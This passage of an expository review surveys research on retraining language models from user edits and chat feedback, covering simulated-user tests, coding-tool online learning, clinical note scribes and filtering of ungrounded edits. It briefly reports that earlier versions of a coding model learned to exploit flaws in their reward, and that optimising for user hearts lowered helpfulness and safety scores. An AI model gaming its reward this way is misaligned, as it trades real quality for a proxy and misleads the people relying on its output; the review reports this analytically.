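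| Method | Trained on strong user's edits | Trained on weak user's edits | Strong user's edits, different test user | Weak user's edits, different test user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Bandit choosing between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

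With the combined loss of DPO and fine-tuning, training on the strong user's edits reduced editing by more than three-quarters. Even the weak user's partial edits reduced it from 0.94 to 0.36. This is probably the best evidence that a model can learn from users who each fix only part of what is wrong, and the result held when the test user changed.

But one standard method, DPO, did worse than no training for both test users. With the strong user's edits, it raised the cost from 0.95 to 1.08. Misra and colleagues do not explain this result, but they found that models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. They trimmed the repetition before scoring, though this may not have removed all of the damage. The overlap between drafts and edits is another possible cause.

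Fine-tuning on the weak user's edits lowered the cost for the original test user by only about 0.01, while the spread between repeated runs was 0.19. The ranking of methods changed again in a companion email-writing task. DPO cut the cost from about 0.5 to 0.34 with either set of edits, but the combined loss didn't help when trained on the weak user's edits. A developer with the same kind of data could therefore choose a respectable method and still release a worse model than the one it replaced.

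A real product would probably gain less than these numbers suggest. The simulated users wanted things that no summariser would guess, such as emojis or a question-and-answer format, so the untrained model's drafts needed changes equal to about 95% of their length. Abridge's users changed about 6% of tokens. The two figures measure slightly different things, but retraining has less to improve in a tool that already suits its users.

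The hidden preferences also concerned style, and the score counted edits rather than errors, so a summary could score well while misreporting the article. The test was therefore poorly suited to detecting the kind of hallucination that Jeong and colleagues found after training on raw edits. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

### Feedback from recorded chats

People often reply to a chatbot's answer to complain, but they seldom edit it. Two recent projects train models on those replies. The replies come from real users but contain no edited text, so the projects test the broader claim that ordinary use produces good training signals.

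Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried a request again and gave feedback on the previous answer, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages were praise. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer the users' requests and then revise its answers using the feedback. They used a reward model to discard revisions that scored worse than the original answers, then trained Llama with DPO to prefer the remaining revisions.

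To test the result, they took later conversations from 100 users and used OpenAI's o3 model to compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards, or 54.9% when it also had a short description of the user's tastes. In a separate study, ten people rated 50 responses each, and the trained model beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

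User feedback accounted for fewer than six points of that 19.5-point improvement. In one control experiment, Llama rewrote its answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint or its earlier answer, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons, so about 14 points of the improvement needed no feedback from users.

Without the quality filters, the gain on these user-based tests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Researchers disagree about how much noise limits the value of chat feedback, but this experiment gives little support for training on unfiltered feedback.

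Two other findings are more favourable to retraining. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on roughly the same amount of data from ten, which suggests that a shared model benefits from having many kinds of users. What users contribute may also be more valuable than its size implies. According to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions that draw on a user's feedback contain a larger share of substantive, rather than stylistic, improvements than revisions that don't.

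Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without revised answers and reward models. They show the model the user's next message and check how this changes the probability of each word in the answer that came before it. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_i$ for a token of the answer and $o$ for the user's next message, the training signal is

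$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but then repeats the point in a full sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the model gives the word "water" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in its input and 0.1 with it. Then $A_i$ is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, about −1.8, and training makes that word less likely in such answers. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly the same, so training barely changes the model.

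The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions. It also improved on creative writing, general knowledge, and hard maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard maths and coding prompts.

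When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. Filtering helped here too, but skipping it did much less harm than in Jin and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that irrelevant replies produce almost no training signal.

Plain fine-tuning on the chatbot answers in the selected conversations lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer who fine-tunes on edited summaries is in a better position, because users have at least had a chance to fix the text.

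The same project includes a small summarisation test, again with a simulated user, who wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the judging model preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. Models evidently pick up one person's consistent taste very quickly, though this is much easier than learning from thousands of users who disagree.

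### Live tests in coding and chat

A few companies have gone further and tested retrained models on their own users. The best-known example is the coding tool Cursor. The company itself reported the results for Cursor's two models, Tab and Composer.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to the code, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. They trained it on whether people accepted its suggestions, not on edited text. In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

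$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making suggestions only when it expects users to accept them at least a quarter of the time.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement for a coding tool, but it comes mostly from learning when to suggest nothing. A scribe still has to produce a note. If it learned to drop every statement that users might change, it would leave out more, and omissions are already the most common error in these notes.

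Cursor's other example is Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. The company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. In an A/B test, where different users get different versions, code written by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and his co-authors give no sample sizes or margins of error. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which might have pleased users by itself. Earlier versions had learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

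The largest of these tests comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict those hearts, which people give to about one message in a thousand. They ran three versions of the chatbot side by side, each on at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a small weight in training and by 28% with a larger weight. Helpfulness scores fell in both cases, but further with the larger weight, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both.

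In the tests of Tab and the Meta chatbot, the measure that rose closely resembled the one the developers had trained the model to raise. The tests are important to the case for retraining because they show that companies can collect signals from ordinary use, train on them and change how real users respond, but they do not show that the work itself got better.

The Airbnb pilot comes a little closer, because reviewers also assessed the drafts. Zhao and colleagues had 40 agents label drafts during more than 5,000 cases, then retrained the model that writes replies and the models that find help documents for it. Agents adopted 4.5% more of the new drafts. A helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 after training on offline labels. This fits the argument that feedback from real use makes better training data. But the agents gave deliberate labels, reviewers and software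 filtered those labels, and the tool writes replies rather than summaries.

Code has another advantage over summaries for learning from users. If a programmer accepts a bad change, the program will often fail when someone runs it, and the programmer will come back and fix it. A drug missing from a clinical note is harder to notice because the note still looks complete.

### Summarisation tools in production

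Airbnb has also retrained a summariser on edits. Its support agents have to keep notes on each case. A version of Mixtral, an open model, drafts the notes as bullet points, which agents can correct. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company reuses the corrections. A language model checks each edited bullet, and people check a sample. If a bullet fails, a stronger model rewrites it. A pair of old and new versions goes into the training data only if the new one is clearly better.

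The researchers compared the models on 1,200 past cases, with GPT-4o as the judge. The overall score is the average of completeness, truthfulness and brevity. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples prepared for the task raised it from 0.787 to 0.879, and adding 8,000 examples from agents' edits raised it to 0.885. Nearly all of the second gain came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. Truthfulness was already above 0.99 and hardly changed. The improvement from the edits is statistically reliable but small. Because the edits were checked and partly rewritten before training, the result does not show whether training on them as agents left them would also help.

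Airbnb then tried the system on live cases. It compared sites that adopted the system with sites that did not, before and after the change, and found that agents at the adopting sites spent 3% less time on each case, and up to 9% less on cases that involved three or more agents. But along with the retrained model, these sites started to get notes during conversations instead of at the end, and a new filter removed trivial bullets. Wu and colleagues attribute the time savings to agents writing and rereading less, which might have happened with the old model too.

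Included Health's attempt was less successful, despite its 130,000 edited notes. The company does not keep transcripts, so Morse and colleagues could not retrain the model that writes the notes from conversations. Instead, they trained a small second model, BART, to turn a draft into something like the clinician's final version. They tried it on the section about the patient's current illness, which BART shortened by 17%, compared with about 4% on average for clinicians.

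BART's output was also further from the clinicians' final text than the unedited drafts were. On BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, the drafts scored 0.97 and BART's versions 0.92. This comparison favours the drafts because clinicians had started from them, the reason Yao and colleagues gave. The excessive shortening is a clearer fault. BART removed some repetition, but it also removed some pertinent negatives, which are statements that a patient does not have a symptom that would affect the diagnosis. Without the transcript, it could not learn whether a clinician had deleted such a statement because it was false or because it was unnecessary. Morse and colleagues left testing with clinicians to future work.

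Nobody appears to have published a live trial in which some users of a summarisation tool get a model retrained on edits and others get the old model, with everything else kept the same. This is not strong evidence against retraining, because companies run such tests privately and have no duty to report them. But companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones, so the unpublished tests may not have gone well. For now, the belief that retraining on edits gives users better summaries depends on offline scores, simulated users and results from other kinds of products.

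To find out whether retraining improves summaries, a developer would have to run the trial. Reviewers would need to check a sample of the final summaries against their sources, since users may correct a new model less simply because they trust it more. The trial would also have to be large. Suppose each summary is either complete or not, and retraining raises the share of complete ones from 82.4% to 84.2%, the size of Airbnb's offline gain. By a common rule of thumb, the trial would need about 7,000 reviewed summaries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

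## The case for filtering edits first

Developers who train on raw edits accept some wrong corrections because they expect most to be right. The argument for filtering is that even a true correction that matters to the patient can be a bad example for the model to copy.

Some edits add information that was not in the recording, such as a laboratory result that arrives after the visit. Suppose a doctor adds "potassium 3.1, started supplements" to a draft that the scribe wrote from the recording alone. The edit improves the note, but training on this pair rewards the model for writing a number that it could not have got from its input.

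Jeong and colleagues call an edit actionable if it reveals a gap in the model's abilities rather than in the information it was given. Their study is the most direct test so far of what happens when developers train a model on edits that aren't actionable, and of whether removing those edits first helps.

### Why a true edit can teach a model to invent

Let $z$ stand for whatever the clinician knew that the source $x$ did not contain. The edited summary $y'$ depends on both, but the model sees only $x$. Given unlimited examples, the model with the lowest supervised fine-tuning loss is

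$$\pi(y' \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y' \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is how often each piece of hidden information accompanies a source like $x$, and $p(y' \mid x, z)$ is how often clinicians who have that information end up with the summary $y'$. The model behaves as if it guessed the hidden information and then wrote the summary a clinician would write if the guess were true.

If clinicians add a potassium result to 40 of every 100 notes on similar visits, this model will put one in about 40 of every 100 drafts, as long as it picks words at the rates it has learned. The values will fall in the usual range, but they won't come from the patients' own results. Training on more edits doesn't help, because it only makes the model match those rates more closely.

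The same thing happens outside clinical notes. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) gives an example from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Some Cochrane summaries contain the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that is not in the input text. Models fine-tuned on these summaries learned to write the phrase with incorrect dates.

### How often users add what the source lacks

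To find out how common such additions are, Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 anonymised encounters from a deployed clinical scribe, dating from 2023 to 2026 and covering more than 50 specialties at several US institutions. They looked only at the assessment and plan, the section of each note where the clinician sets out a diagnosis and the next steps. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes by hand and confirmed the flag in 80% of them. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%, hence the estimate of more than 45%.

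Because twenty notes is a small sample, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits in the notes that the language model did not flag. On the other hand, the assessment and plan relies on the clinician's judgement more than most sections do, so the rest of the note may contain fewer ungrounded edits. Even at the low end, a developer who trained on everything would be using many examples that no model could have produced without fabricating information.

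The figure is for whole notes, not individual edits. A note with one ungrounded edit may also contain several good ones, which a developer would lose by discarding the whole note. Jeong and colleagues therefore sort individual edits.

### Three ways to sort an edit

One edited note might contain a corrected ward, a laboratory result added from elsewhere and a switch to bullet points. The researchers first split these changes into atomic edits, each the smallest change that serves a single intention. They then classify each edit in three ways.

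An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content. Changing "transferred to the CICU" to "transferred to the SICU" is clinical because it changes the patient's recorded unit from cardiac intensive care to surgical intensive care. Changing "year old" to "y.o." isn't clinical because it only abbreviates the wording. Clinical edits include fixing an error, adding something the draft left out, cutting a correct but inessential detail, and making a statement more specific, more certain or less certain.

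Clinical edits are also either grounded or ungrounded. Suppose a clinician changes "antibiotics" to "vancomycin". The edit is grounded if the source names the drug, and ungrounded if the clinician only remembers prescribing it. The typed words are the same either way, so a company that keeps no transcripts, such as Included Health, cannot tell which kind of edit it has.

Ungrounded edits are often accurate. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built software that checks statements about a patient against the patient's health record. They point out that clinicians may know things the available notes lack, for example from reading notes from other hospital units and outpatient clinics, or from talking with the patient and the care team at the bedside. When a statement has no counterpart in the record, the software cannot tell whether it is an invention or new information.

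A training filter can remove both users' inventions and their private knowledge, because the model couldn't have derived the statement in either case. The filter is less useful against a wrong edit that the record supports. Chung and colleagues point out that health records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that people have copied from one note to the next. A user who wrongly changes a dose to match an old note has therefore made an edit that the record supports.

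Finally, edits are either personal, like switching to bullet points, or global, meaning that most clinicians would make them to the same draft, like correcting the wrong ward. Personal edits are mostly about style, but some affect clinical content, because clinicians differ in how much background they include and how firmly they word a diagnosis.

### Raw edits in hospital summaries

Since real edits from deployed scribes are not public, Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. For 5,821 admissions, they had three small open models use every earlier note in the patient's record to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay.

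GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's edits. It first changed each draft's clinical content to match the summary that a real clinician had written for the same admission, then changed the style to match. Every fact it added therefore came from that clinician's summary, including facts that appear nowhere in the earlier notes. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

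The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own drafts and compared the result with the original model. MEDCON measures how well the medical concepts in a model's summary match those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before calculating it, the researchers removed every claim that human annotators had found unsupported from the clinicians' summaries, so a model earned no credit for including those claims. The accuracy score rates the summary against the source on a scale from 1 to 5.

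| Model | MEDCON, untrained | MEDCON, raw edits | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, raw edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 (+0.130) | 2.32 | 2.14 (−0.18) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 (+0.127) | 3.39 | 1.94 (−1.45) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 (+0.073) | 2.92 | 1.95 (−0.97) |

All three models covered topics more like those clinicians cover, but what they wrote became less accurate, and two other measures of grounding also fell. A developer who checked only agreement with clinicians' notes would have released all three as improvements.

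Fine-tuning on the clinicians' original summaries, with no drafts or edits involved, also raised agreement and lowered grounding in all three models. The problem therefore arises whenever people write the training text using information the model doesn't have, not only when they edit drafts.

### Undoing the ungrounded edits

Jeong and colleagues propose repairing the edited summaries before training. They give GPT-5.5 the draft, the edited summary and the source. The model lists the atomic edits, records the exact words before and after each one, and tags each edit in the three ways described above. The filter then undoes the unwanted edits by deleting text the clinician added, restoring text the clinician deleted, and changing replaced words back to the draft's wording. A last pass repairs broken grammar, though skipping it made little difference to the results. In the potassium example,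 the training text would lose "potassium 3.1" but keep any correction that the recording supports.

The researchers tested how much the ungrounded edits mattered by undoing different shares of them and retraining Qwen each time. The accuracy scores below use the five-point scale again.

| Training text for Qwen | MEDCON | Accuracy | Claims the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90.0% |
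| Raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75.3% |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 2.21 | 78.3% |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 2.40 | 81.1% |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 2.72 | 82.8% |
| 100% undone | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88.0% |

MEDCON scores barely change from one retrained model to the next, while accuracy rises steadily. The ungrounded edits caused most of the harm and almost none of the gain. This is the study's strongest result, because the study changed one factor gradually and the outcome changed with it.

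Jeong and colleagues also take this as a sign that filtering helps even if the tagger misses some ungrounded edits. Filtering does still help in that case, but removing the last quarter of these edits accounts for more than 40% of the recovery in accuracy, so a tagger that misses one in four would lose much of the benefit. Also, "100%" here means all the ungrounded edits that the tagger found, and there may have been others.

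Gemma did even better. Its accuracy rose from 2.32 to 3.16 after training on filtered edits, presumably because the grounded edits corrected mistakes it had been making. The retrained models also wrote longer summaries (Qwen's averaged 220 words, up from 109), which gave them more chances to get something wrong.

To check the findings, eight nurse practitioners compared summaries from the retrained and untrained models for 10 admissions, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. The raw-edit model's summary was worse grounded than the untrained model's in eight admissions and better in two. The summary from the model trained on grounded edits was better than the untrained model's in three admissions, equal in six and worse in one.

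Ten admissions are weak evidence on their own. If two models were equally good and never tied, a split of 8 to 2 or wider would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The comparison agrees with the automatic scores, which cover far more summaries. But nobody asked the nurse practitioners which summary they would rather work with, so the only evidence that filtered training makes summaries more useful is the summaries' overlap with clinicians' notes.

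### What to put in place of an ungrounded edit

Restoring the draft's wording can reintroduce errors. Suppose the draft mentions penicillin and the clinician changes it to vancomycin, but neither drug appears in the source. The edit is ungrounded, so the filter restores "penicillin" and the model trains on its own error. Deleting both drugs would be safer.

Another option is to rewrite the passage using the source. Adams, Shing and colleagues did this with summaries written by clinicians in MIMIC-III, in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022). One summary stated that a patient with a cough had received two cough medicines, neither of which appeared in the notes matched to it. Their model rewrote the sentence to keep the cough, drop the medicines and add that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support mentioned in the notes.

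They chose rewriting because discarding examples loses too much data in medicine. Researchers working on three collections of news articles had dropped unsupported summaries and kept between 66% and 99% of their data, but in the hospital summaries an automatic test classed 59% of sentences as unsupported. Models trained on the rewritten summaries were more faithful and more informative than models trained on the originals or a filtered set, according to both automatic measures and human reviewers.

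Loss truncation takes less work because it needs no tagger. It ignores training examples on which the model's loss is unusually high, in the hope that these are the unsupported ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* found that the method reduced invented details, but that a considerable proportion of the summaries still contained them. Loss truncation also looks like a poor fit for user edits. The model's loss is high on a user's correction whether or not the source supports it, so truncation would tend to discard good corrections along with bad ones.

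Developers who use a word-by-word loss such as SALT could also leave the words of an ungrounded edit out of the loss. Jeong and colleagues did not try this. They tested filtering only with supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on DPO or SALT is unknown.

### Can software sort the edits reliably?

How well filtering works depends on how accurate the tags are. The table shows how often the GPT-5.5 tagger agreed with human experts, and how often the experts were unanimous. The middle row covers edits of Gemma's drafts. The tagger's agreement on grounding was 80% for Qwen and 75% for Llama.

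| Distinction | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | 63% |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | 64% |

Clinicians also find grounding hard to judge, so an agreement rate of 78% is less mediocre than it sounds. Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements against patients' records. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims from summaries written by a language model, but on only 73.3% of claims from human-written summaries. Agreement dropped to 33% on the human-written claims that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, which are the kind a filter has to classify.

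Their software shows a similar gap. Its best agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 88.8% on claims from model-written summaries and 79.2% on claims from human-written ones, even though the human-written claims were tested on an easier version of the task, with two labels instead of three. Chung and colleagues expect its performance to fall towards the lower figure when people edit a draft, because editing brings in outside knowledge. Human reviewers are not a realistic substitute at the scale of a live product, since the human checking took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement.

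The experiment by Jeong and colleagues also risks circularity, because GPT-5.5 both wrote the simulated edits and sorted them. The researchers therefore repeated the sorting and filtering with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8. When filtering for grounding, the two models agreed on whether to keep or undo an edit about 82% of the time. With Opus as the filter, Qwen's accuracy after training was 2.85, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5.5 did the filtering and 3.39 before any training. Gemma reached 2.68, above its score before training but well below the 3.16 it reached with GPT-5.5 as the filter.

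Filtering helped with either model, but how much of the damage it repaired depended on which model tagged the edits. GPT-5.5 may be the better tagger, or its own edits may be easier for it to sort. If the second explanation is right, the Opus figures better indicate what a developer should expect with real users.

### How far simulated edits resemble real ones

GPT-5.5 edited far more heavily than most users do. It made 23 to 25 edits to the average draft, and Qwen's drafts grew from 107 words to 305. About 28% of the edits to Llama's drafts were ungrounded, or roughly seven per summary. By comparison, Abridge's users changed about 6% of tokens, and if the 45% estimate is right, more than half of real edited notes contain no ungrounded edits. Training on raw edits from a real product would probably do less damage than it did here, but would probably also bring smaller gains.

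The database also makes the problem look worse than it is. According to Chung and colleagues, MIMIC-III contains notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but no notes from other inpatient units or clinic visits. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some edits count as ungrounded only because the note that would support them is missing.

An older experiment used neither the simulated editor nor the automatic tagger. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) started with 100 summaries that doctors had written for their patients. Two medical students found 286 details that the source text didn't support, after spending 30 hours each marking them and another six hours settling their differences. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of these details are not errors, since doctors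 often include information that was never written down or that changed just before discharge.

They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on versions without the marked details. Summaries from the first copy averaged 2.60 unsupported or wrong details, compared with 1.55 from the second. Both copies left out nearly the same number of key facts per summary, 3.77 and 3.73. The test covered only 20 summaries from each copy, and the counts varied widely between summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But real doctors wrote the text and people cleaned it, and the result is in the same direction as the simulated one.

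GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, benefited less. It was given five example summaries in its prompt instead of being trained. It averaged 0.70 unsupported details per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned examples and 0.45 with no examples, so even cleaned examples were hardly better than none. Jeong and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how much a leading model of 2026 would lose from training on raw edits or gain from training on filtered ones.

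### Separating errors from preferences

Yao and colleagues raised part of this problem in the ethics statement of their 2023 paper on SALT. They warned that a developer does not know whether a user changed a draft because it was wrong or because of personal taste. They wanted future systems to separate the two, using error corrections to improve the model and preferences to personalise it for each user, although their own experiments trained on both together.

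Jeong and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which undid personal edits as well as ungrounded ones. Qwen and Llama got their best grounding scores this way, but their agreement with clinicians' notes improved less than when the filter undid only ungrounded edits. The gain on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, was between a third and two-thirds smaller. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a score based on wording penalises any model that hasn't learned the clinicians' style, but the gains on measures of medical content shrank too. In the expert comparison, the resulting model was better than the untrained one in only five of ten admissions, equal in one and worse in four.

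The tagger is the most likely cause. The researchers had picked the 25 test edits so that its labels divided almost evenly between global and personal, so random labelling would produce about the same 52% agreement rate. The personal label also covered much more than style, since by the study's own counts about seven in ten of the edits given that label changed clinical content. The stricter filter was therefore undoing many substantive changes to the summaries, with little evidence that these were matters of taste.

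A better tagger might not solve this, because the experts themselves were unanimous on only 64% of the edits. A developer with many users could also decide which edits to train on by counting how many users make the same kind of change. If nearly every cardiologist adds the dose after a drug's name, the drafts should probably include it. The simulated dataset could not show such patterns because it had only one editor for each admission. Jeong and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether personal edits could help adapt a tool to the place where people use it.

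## The case for leaving the shared model unchanged

No filter catches every bad edit, and training the shared model on one can affect every user's drafts. Some developers would therefore leave the shared weights unchanged and store the lessons from edits as text outside the model. The tool adds the relevant text to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the source.

Suppose a doctor wrongly deletes fish oil from a draft, and the tool stores a sentence saying that this doctor doesn't want supplements in notes. The mistake affects only that doctor's later notes. The doctor can read the stored sentence and delete it, whereas nobody can search a model's weights for the effect of one edit. The sentence also takes effect on the next note, without a training run.

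*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) adds that fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be very expensive, and that it could make the model worse at other tasks or undo the safety guarantees that came from testing before release. The cost objection is much weaker against retraining one shared model, because a single training run serves everybody.

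The safety argument is also weaker than it looks, because the tool's behaviour depends on the prompt as well as the weights. The weights stay as the developer tested them, but users' edits now change the prompt, and nobody tested the model with those additions.

### From an edit to a written preference

Gao and colleagues built an algorithm called CIPHER, which describes a user's taste in words. It works as follows:

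1. When a new source $x$ arrives, a small language model converts it into a vector $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers. Similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. CIPHER compares this vector with those of earlier sources and picks the $k$ closest, where $k$ is 1 or 5. Its measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:
$$\cos(x, x_i) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert}$$
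3. Each earlier source has a written preference attached, such as "bullet points, brief". If $k$ is more than 1, the main model merges these into one description, $f$.
4. The main model writes the draft $y$ from the source and a prompt that includes $f$.
5. The user edits the draft into $y'$.
6. If the edit distance is above a set threshold, the main model compares $y$ with $y'$ and writes a new preference that explains the change. Otherwise CIPHER assumes that $f$ was right and keeps it.
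7. CIPHER stores the resulting preference with the vector $\phi(x)$ for future use.

In the summarisation test, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and a second copy of GPT-4 played the user. Each run covered 200 documents from five kinds of source. As in the later tests by Misra and colleagues, the user had different preferences for each kind, which the model writing the drafts could not see.

The table gives the total number of token changes the user made over the 200 documents, averaged over three runs, and the number of tokens the model read and wrote.

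| Method | Total edit distance | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 150,000 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 199,000 |
| One preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 889,000 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 800,000 |
| Five similar past edits, with a request to infer the preference first | 40,747 | 682,000 |
| CIPHER, five similar sources | 32,974 | 300,000 |
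| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 167,000 |

CIPHER reduced editing of summaries by almost a third. In a companion email-writing task, its best version reduced editing by 73%. Showing the model past edits directly also helped with summaries, but it used more than twice as many tokens as CIPHER because drafts and edited summaries are long.

Using one preference for every document led to more editing than learning nothing. Editing rose by 20% when the model kept updating the preference and by 35% when it stopped after five edits, although the second figure varied widely between runs. Even a setting learned for the right user can therefore do harm. For example, a doctor who likes bullet points in follow-up notes may want paragraphs in referral letters.

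In the last row of the table, GPT-4 had the true preference in its prompt and wrote drafts that needed 86% less editing, so its weights were hardly the obstacle. The difficulty was working out the preference from the edits, and CIPHER closed only about 37% of the gap between no learning and the true preference. Gao and colleagues found that CIPHER often missed that the user wanted "brief" text or "short sentences". For film reviews, the user wanted direct, concise questions and answers, but one preference stored at round 199 still included "Whimsical Clarity".

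The researchers also ran two small checks with people. In 11 of 15 pairs, a majority of seven judges preferred CIPHER's summary to one written from past edits. Three other people edited a mix of outputs to match a stated preference, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's outputs as to those written with the true preference. None of these people were editing for their own purposes. Much of the argument for reversibility also assumes that users would read and correct their stored preferences, which nobody tested.

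The hidden preferences in the CIPHER tests all concerned style. CIPHER is therefore a promising way to use the personal edits that Jeong and colleagues treat as noise in training data, but its results provide little evidence about wrong doses or missing drugs.

### Edited summaries as examples

An earlier experiment used real people and no written preferences. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 39 crowd workers edit one-sentence summaries of news articles, ten per session. After each edit, the system added the article and the edited summary to the prompt for the next one, so by the tenth article the model had nine examples from the same user. The researchers ran 20 sessions with each of four models.

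Editing fell over the session with TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3, but rose with TextBabbage, a smaller version. Lee and colleagues suggest that TextDavinci was better at learning users' preferences from examples. That is plausible, but no group used the same model without the examples, so users may have changed how much they edited for other reasons. Users rated TextDavinci highest of the four models on whether it had improved as they edited, but gave it an average of only 2.6 out of 5.

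Both models are very old, and current ones learn much better from examples. But the TextBabbage result still shows that good corrections in the prompt don't help a model that can't learn from them.

### Learning from corrections with frozen weights

Researchers have since extended the approach to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem report the most relevant recent experiment in *Learning on the Job* (2026). They tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests and could search about 700 policy documents. It passed a request if it left the bank's database in the right state.

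The agent attempted each task four times, starting a new conversation each time. One version kept nothing between attempts. Another was told after each attempt only whether it had passed. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The two versions with memory turned this feedback into short written rules, such as "when this happens, do that", which they could search for on later attempts.

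Mistral Large, an open model, passed 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with pass-or-fail verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. The rules each model wrote also worked when the researchers gave them to the other model. Mistral reached 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's.

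These are large gains for an unchanged model, but the agent was repeating tasks whose answers it had already received. Tablan and colleagues deny that the memory merely stored answers, partly because the rules helped a different model. But that model attempted the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped it too.

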